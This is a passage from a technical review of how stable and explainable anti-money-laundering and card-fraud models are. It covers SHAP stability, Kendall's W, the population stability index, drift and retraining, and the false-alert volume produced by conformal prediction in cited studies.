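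*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* proposes an explanation that the institution can put directly into the narrative of its report to the authorities. That seems unwise for SHAP values or for unchecked text from a language model. The authorities would receive any exaggerated figure, and even an accurate explanation may contain nothing that belongs in a report. In OCBC's model, the most influential input was the customer's age, with older customers more likely to be flagged. Age may accurately explain a score, but it is not evidence of laundering.

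The same finding is valuable to the validator. SHAP values for hundreds of customers showed that age was driving the alerts, so a validator could ask whether older people really act as mules more often or whether the labels are skewed. A validation file for a tree ensemble should record which version of TreeSHAP the bank used and, for the interventional version, the reference accounts. The weights of a short regression or the curves of an additive model are better evidence than SHAP values, because the validator can check the model itself.

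A validation file should not use attention weights as evidence of what the model relied on. For a graph network, a bank could repeat the test of Shahbazi and colleagues by planting rings in a copy of its own payment network, using far more than five payments per pattern. It could also delete the payments that GNNExplainer selects and measure how far the score falls. From results like the 8% overlap for gather-scatter, the validator would learn which kinds of alert need a fuller manual review.

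An auditor needs to see, perhaps two years later, why the system raised an alert and what the analyst did about it. For a rule or a regression, the bank can reconstruct the reason if it has kept the account's inputs and the version of the model. It can also reproduce TreeSHAP values if it has kept the settings, because the same model, inputs and settings always give the same values. GNNExplainer usually starts its search from random numbers, so a repeat run may select different payments, and the bank should store the explanation that the analyst saw. The bank should also store any text from a language model with the SHAP values behind it, so that an auditor can tell whether an error came from the monitoring model, the SHAP values or the text.

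## Tests of stability across retraining, small changes and time

An auditor who reads an explanation two years after it was stored is probably reading about a model that the bank has since retrained. The retrained model may give the same customer a different score, or the same score for different reasons. Advocates of simple models often argue that these models change less, but that depends on the cause of the change, which may be another training run, a slightly different input or the passage of time. Most of the tests come from card fraud and lending, where labels arrive sooner than in money laundering.

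### How to measure change

A researcher can train the same model several times with different random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training, and report the standard deviation of its F1 or AUPRC. This shows how much accuracy depends on the seed, but not whether each run flags the same payments. In the first chapter's example, two versions with the same recall each catch 700 illicit payments, but could have as few as 400 of them in common.

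The overlap measure from the GNNExplainer test also measures this difference. Here, 400 payments are in both sets and 1,000 are in at least one, so the overlap is 40%. The same measure works for lists of reasons. If two lists of ten leading inputs share eight, they have 12 different inputs between them, so the overlap is 8/12, or about 67%.

For more than two rankings, researchers often use Kendall's W:

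W = 12 × S / [m² × (n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of rankings and n the number of inputs. S is the sum of the squared differences between each input's rank total and the average total. Suppose two trained models rank three inputs in the order payers, payment size, account age, and a third model swaps the last two. The rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, their average is 6, and S is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. W is then 168 / 216, or 0.78, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

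The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a distribution has moved over time:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The bank divides customers into bands by score, or by the value of one input. For band i, eᵢ is the share of customers at training time and aᵢ is the share now.

| Score band | At training | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% | 0.0154 |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
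| High | 10% | 15% | 0.0203 |

The total population stability index (PSI) is about 0.047. Lenders commonly treat a PSI below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change. These limits work badly for rare events. If the share of customers above the alert threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the bank's alerts double, but a PSI calculated with one band on each side of the threshold is only 0.0007. A monitoring team should therefore count alerts as well.

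The population stability index (PSI) cannot show whether the reasons for a model's scores have changed. *CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk assessment system, uses it alongside the overlap and rank correlation of the leading SHAP inputs, comparing loans from 2017 and 2018 with those from a training period that ended in 2016.

### Training the same model again

A hand-written rule does not change when a bank retrains its other models. A logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so the random seed does not affect it. This stability is an advantage of transparent models, though a new sample of customers can still shift the regression's weights, especially those on correlated inputs.

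Tree ensembles use random choices in training, but these barely affect their accuracy. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.781. The SHAP rankings were less uniform, and whether an input kept its rank across the models depended on its importance.

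*When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (Uddin, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of explanations across model types. It uses 590,540 online card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and trains on the earliest 60% and tests on the latest 20%. It compares XGBoost, a transformer, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a card's payments in order) and a GraphSAGE graph network that links payments by card and by region and product. Uddin trained each model with three seeds and explained its predictions for the same 2,000 test payments.

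| Model | AUPRC (standard deviation) | Agreement of reasons across seeds (W) | Overlap of top ten reasons after 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.504 (0.003) | 0.907 | 0.654 |
| LSTM | 0.349 (0.006) | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Transformer | 0.381 (0.003) | 0.858 | 0.993 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.374 (0.003) | 0.826 | 0.992 |

Across seeds, the LSTM's explanations were the most consistent, followed by XGBoost's and then the graph network's. The graph network's figure covers only the payment's own columns, because Uddin held the data from neighbouring payments fixed. In the scheme with O and D, such a test would not show whether a retrained network still pointed to O. All three seeds also used the same training data, whereas a bank retrains on newer payments, so the figures probably understate how much a bank's explanations would change.

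An earlier version of this study, *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, April 2026), came to a different conclusion. It reported a W of 0.991 for XGBoost and 0.496 for the LSTM, and advised banks to rely on the tree model's explanations in documents for regulators. The test measured how much each model's ranking of inputs changed across different samples of 200 payments, without retraining the model. The graph network scored a perfect 1.000, but the inputs ranked were 64 internal numbers rather than columns that an analyst could read.

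In the revised study, Uddin used a different explanation method for the neural models and gave the LSTM each card's history. A similar resampling test gave W = 0.986 for the LSTM and 0.936 for XGBoost. Uddin writes that the earlier conclusion that LSTM explanations are unstable does not hold under the new protocol. A validator who reads "W = 0.99" therefore needs to know which explanation method was used and what varied between the rankings.

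There is some evidence that tree ensembles are more stable in accuracy than the more complex graph networks. On simulated bank payments and on Bitcoin data, the scores of some graph networks varied several times as much across random seeds as those of tree ensembles. The card study shows no such difference in its final design, but in an earlier design its three GraphSAGE runs scored 0.364, 0.365 and 0.207, so a bank that trained the network only once could have got the lowest score.

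### The same accuracy, different customers

A model's F1 score can stay steady across retraining while the suspects it flags change. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave different predictions for the same patients. It also reports that larger models disagreed less because they were more accurate, which is evidence against a general rule that simpler models are more stable.

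When several models perform well, the size of the problem depends on how much their predictions overlap, not on how many models there are. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes this point about predicting reoffending and concludes that disagreement can be much milder than a worst-case analysis suggests. A bank therefore has to measure that overlap on its own customers.

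The precision and recall reported in the card fraud study imply that XGBoost flagged about 3,190 test payments and the LSTM about 3,140. Their decisions differed on 2,880 payments, so they shared only about 1,720 alerts, or 37% of the payments flagged by either model. The two models are not equally accurate, but comparing only their alert counts would not show how much the lists differed.

A McNemar test compares how many cases only the first model got wrong with how many only the second got wrong. Uddin and Aziz had earlier misread a non-significant result as showing that the two models made almost identical errors. The result would also be non-significant if each model made 500 errors on entirely different payments.

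A bank can find the cases whose predictions are likely to flip after retraining by training a second model. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) trains this model on a random resample of the data and ranks cases by how much the two models disagree. On all eight chemistry data sets tested, this ranking predicted which cases would flip better than the single model's own uncertainty did. Analysts could use the same method to identify alerts that depend on chance in training, although it would double the already long training time of a graph network.

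Two models can also flag the same customer for different reasons. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models with identical predictions, across 24 data sets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP values was below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between models of different types, such as tree ensembles and linear models.

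This is partly because an input's SHAP value in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average, whatever the other inputs are, while a tree ensemble can give the number of payers a larger share because the payments are also just under $9,000. Thackshanaramana found perfect agreement between tree models trained on the same data, which seems too favourable given that Uddin's retrained XGBoost models agreed only to about 0.93 on individual payments. Even so, a bank that moves from a logistic regression to a tree ensemble should expect the reasons given for the same alerts to change. An analyst who cleared D in May could mistake the different reasons in June for new evidence.

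### Small changes in the input

Some transparent models change their output abruptly when an input changes slightly. The rule in the second chapter flags accounts that receive more than $25,000 in two days from at least three payers, so for an account with three payers, an increase from $24,990 to $25,010 triggers an alert. In the logistic regression, the same $20 changes z by 0.001.

A tree ensemble lies between the two. Each tree works like a set of rules, and its output jumps at its thresholds, but the ensemble adds up hundreds of trees with different thresholds, so its score usually moves in many small steps. Its explanations can still change noticeably. Suppose many trees test whether an account's average incoming payment exceeds $8,790. If D's average fell by $50 from its current $8,800, D would take the other branch in all of these trees, and TreeSHAP would move part of the credit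 from payment size to other inputs.

This probably explains the last column of the table. Uddin added random noise equal to 1% of each column's standard deviation to 139 continuous columns. About two of the ten leading reasons for an XGBoost score then changed, while the neural models' lists stayed almost the same. The lower-ranked reasons on the XGBoost list may also be nearly tied in importance. Replacing the ten leading columns, out of 445, removed only 56% of what made a fraudulent payment's score unusual, so many other columns mattered too.

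Some of the difference between the trees and the neural networks may come from the explanation method instead of the model. For the neural models, Uddin used Expected Gradients, which smooths the result by averaging 256 samples for each payment, whereas TreeSHAP follows the trees' exact thresholds. The test also covers only one small kind of change. Uddin did not test removing a payment from a graph network's neighbourhood, which is the change a missing record would cause at a bank.

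*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) explains that a model's SHAP values can be stable only if its scores are. The values add up to the score, so if each barely moves, the score barely moves either. Stable scores do not guarantee stable SHAP values, because credit can move between inputs while the score stays the same. In one of the paper's examples, people of nearly the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs.

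Explanations can also be stable without being good. In the card study, the LSTM had the most stable explanations but the lowest AUPRC, and replacing its ten leading columns removed only 38% of the effect. A system that gave the same three reasons for every alert would have perfect overlap but be useless to an analyst.

The claim that simple models are more stable under small input changes holds for logistic regression but not for threshold rules. The only direct test of tree ensembles against neural networks found the neural networks more stable, although they are more complex.

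### Change over time

Scores vary much more over time than across random seeds. In the card study, XGBoost's AUPRC over five consecutive parts of a 42-day test period was 0.424, 0.562, 0.468, 0.488 and 0.565, while its standard deviation across seeds was 0.003. Although the scores varied, XGBoost stayed ahead of the graph network and the LSTM in every part.

Retraining does not always help. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) tested boosted trees on five successive periods of risk data and found an average F1 of 0.87 both with and without retraining, although the model without retraining declined slightly in the last two periods. The classes in that test were split 55 to 45, which makes the problem far easier than finding rare laundering. In the Bitcoin data, where a dark market closed during the test period, even frequent retraining did not restore the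 random forest's performance.

Explanations also change over time. In lending, *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that at most one of the top ten inputs changed between years (their overlap never fell below 0.818). The order of the inputs changed more, and income and employment status gained influence in downturns.

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, used the same card payments as Uddin to test whether old explanations still describe a new model. The detector was an isolation forest, which needs no labels and looks for payments that random splits quickly separate from the rest. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five inputs it ranked highest with typical values and measured how far the score moved. When the inputs were chosen using the original model's explanations, newer models' scores moved 72% to 77% as far as when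 they were chosen using the newer models' own explanations. This gap did not widen over four successive periods.

An old explanation is still informative, but a bank that wants to describe its current model should produce a new one after each retraining. However, replacing the five leading inputs changed the score by only about 3% to 4%, because the isolation forest spread importance over more than 200 inputs. The result may not carry over to models that rely on fewer inputs.

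Banks also need to decide when to retrain their models. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposed system for detecting fraudulent business deposits, suggests an alert when the 30-day average AUPRC falls more than 5% below its baseline, or when a statistical test finds a significant shift in an important input. Staff would then approve the retraining, and a log would record which model version produced each score.

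The triggers look too sensitive. Ozechi found statistically significant shifts in 54% to 70% of inputs in every period, because with 59,054 payments even a tiny difference is significant. In the card study, three of the four changes in XGBoost's AUPRC between consecutive parts of the test period were much larger than 5%. In transaction monitoring, the AUPRC also cannot be up to date if the labels arrive months late. The size of a shift, which the PSI measures, is a better trigger than its statistical significance.

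Graph networks are harder to retrain. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025) argues that limited computing power and budgets make periodic retraining from scratch impractical. Developers can instead update the existing network with recent payments, but a network that learns new laundering patterns can stop recognising old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to mix stored examples of old patterns into each update. A tree ensemble avoids most of this trouble because it is quick to rebuild. Uddin trained XGBoost on up to half of the card data in under ten seconds.

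There is little evidence on how the performance of monitoring models changes over several years. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* covers ten months of simulated payments and makes no claim about drift over longer periods. The simulator of Östman and colleagues lets researchers choose which laundering patterns occur and when they start and end, so it could be used to test how each kind of model performs when launderers switch from fan-in to cycles after training. None of these studies shows that simple models stay accurate longer, and even a fixed rule can become less accurate once launderers know its thresholds.

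### Conformal prediction and 180,000 "confident" alerts

A bank may also want a measure of certainty that stays valid on later payments. Shahbazi and colleagues tried to provide one for their graph networks with conformal prediction, which turns a model's score into a set of possible labels with a target error rate.

The method sets two score limits using validation payments, which the model did not train on. For a 90% target, about 90% of the illicit validation payments score at or above the first limit, and about 90% of the normal ones score at or below the second. Suppose these limits are 0.40 and 0.35. A new payment scoring 0.93 gets only the label "illicit", one scoring 0.10 gets only "normal", and one scoring 0.37 gets neither. If the limit for normal payments were 0.50 instead, a payment scoring 0.45 would get both labels, and an analyst would have to decide.

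At the 90% coverage target, Shahbazi and colleagues' best network gave the correct label to 95.11% of illicit payments and 88.80% of normal ones, with overall coverage of 89.64%. They describe this as close to the target and stress that nearly every payment received exactly one label. The network gave 14.56% of the 1,237,769 test payments the single label "illicit". That is about 180,000 alerts, in data with 2,094 illicit payments. Even if the method had found all of those, only about 1.2% of the alerts would have been correct.

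The guarantee allows this because it limits the share of normal payments that lose the label "normal", not the share of alerts that are wrong. When more than 99.8% of payments are normal, a permitted error of 10% among them means more than 120,000 false alerts, however good the model is. With a simple score threshold, the same network had a precision of 63.77% and a recall of 69.94%, which implies about 2,300 alerts. The conformal labels flagged about 530 more illicit payments but produced roughly 178,000 more alerts. At the 20 minutes per review assumed in the Rwandan study, 180,000 alerts would take 60,000 hours.

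The reported figures also conflict with each other. Only 85.39% of the payments received the label "normal", and none received both labels, so coverage of normal payments cannot have been 88.80%. If the 88.80% is correct and the share of "illicit" labels is wrong, the practical conclusion is the same, because there would have been at most about 140,000 alerts, of which about 1.4% were correct.

With a stricter target of 99%, the share of payments labelled only "illicit" fell to 2.65%, or about 33,000, but another 11.96%, about 148,000, received both labels and would need a person to decide. The double labels reflect the model's uncertainty more accurately, but a bank could hardly review so many payments.

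The method sets a separate limit for each class, so a change in how common laundering is does not by itself break the guarantee. This suits monitoring, where the illicit share can change, as it did from 0.10% in the validation data to 0.17% in the test data. But the guarantee assumes that future illicit payments resemble those in the validation data. If launderers change their methods, the share of illicit payments that the model catches can fall below the target, and the bank would learn of it only when new labels arrived.
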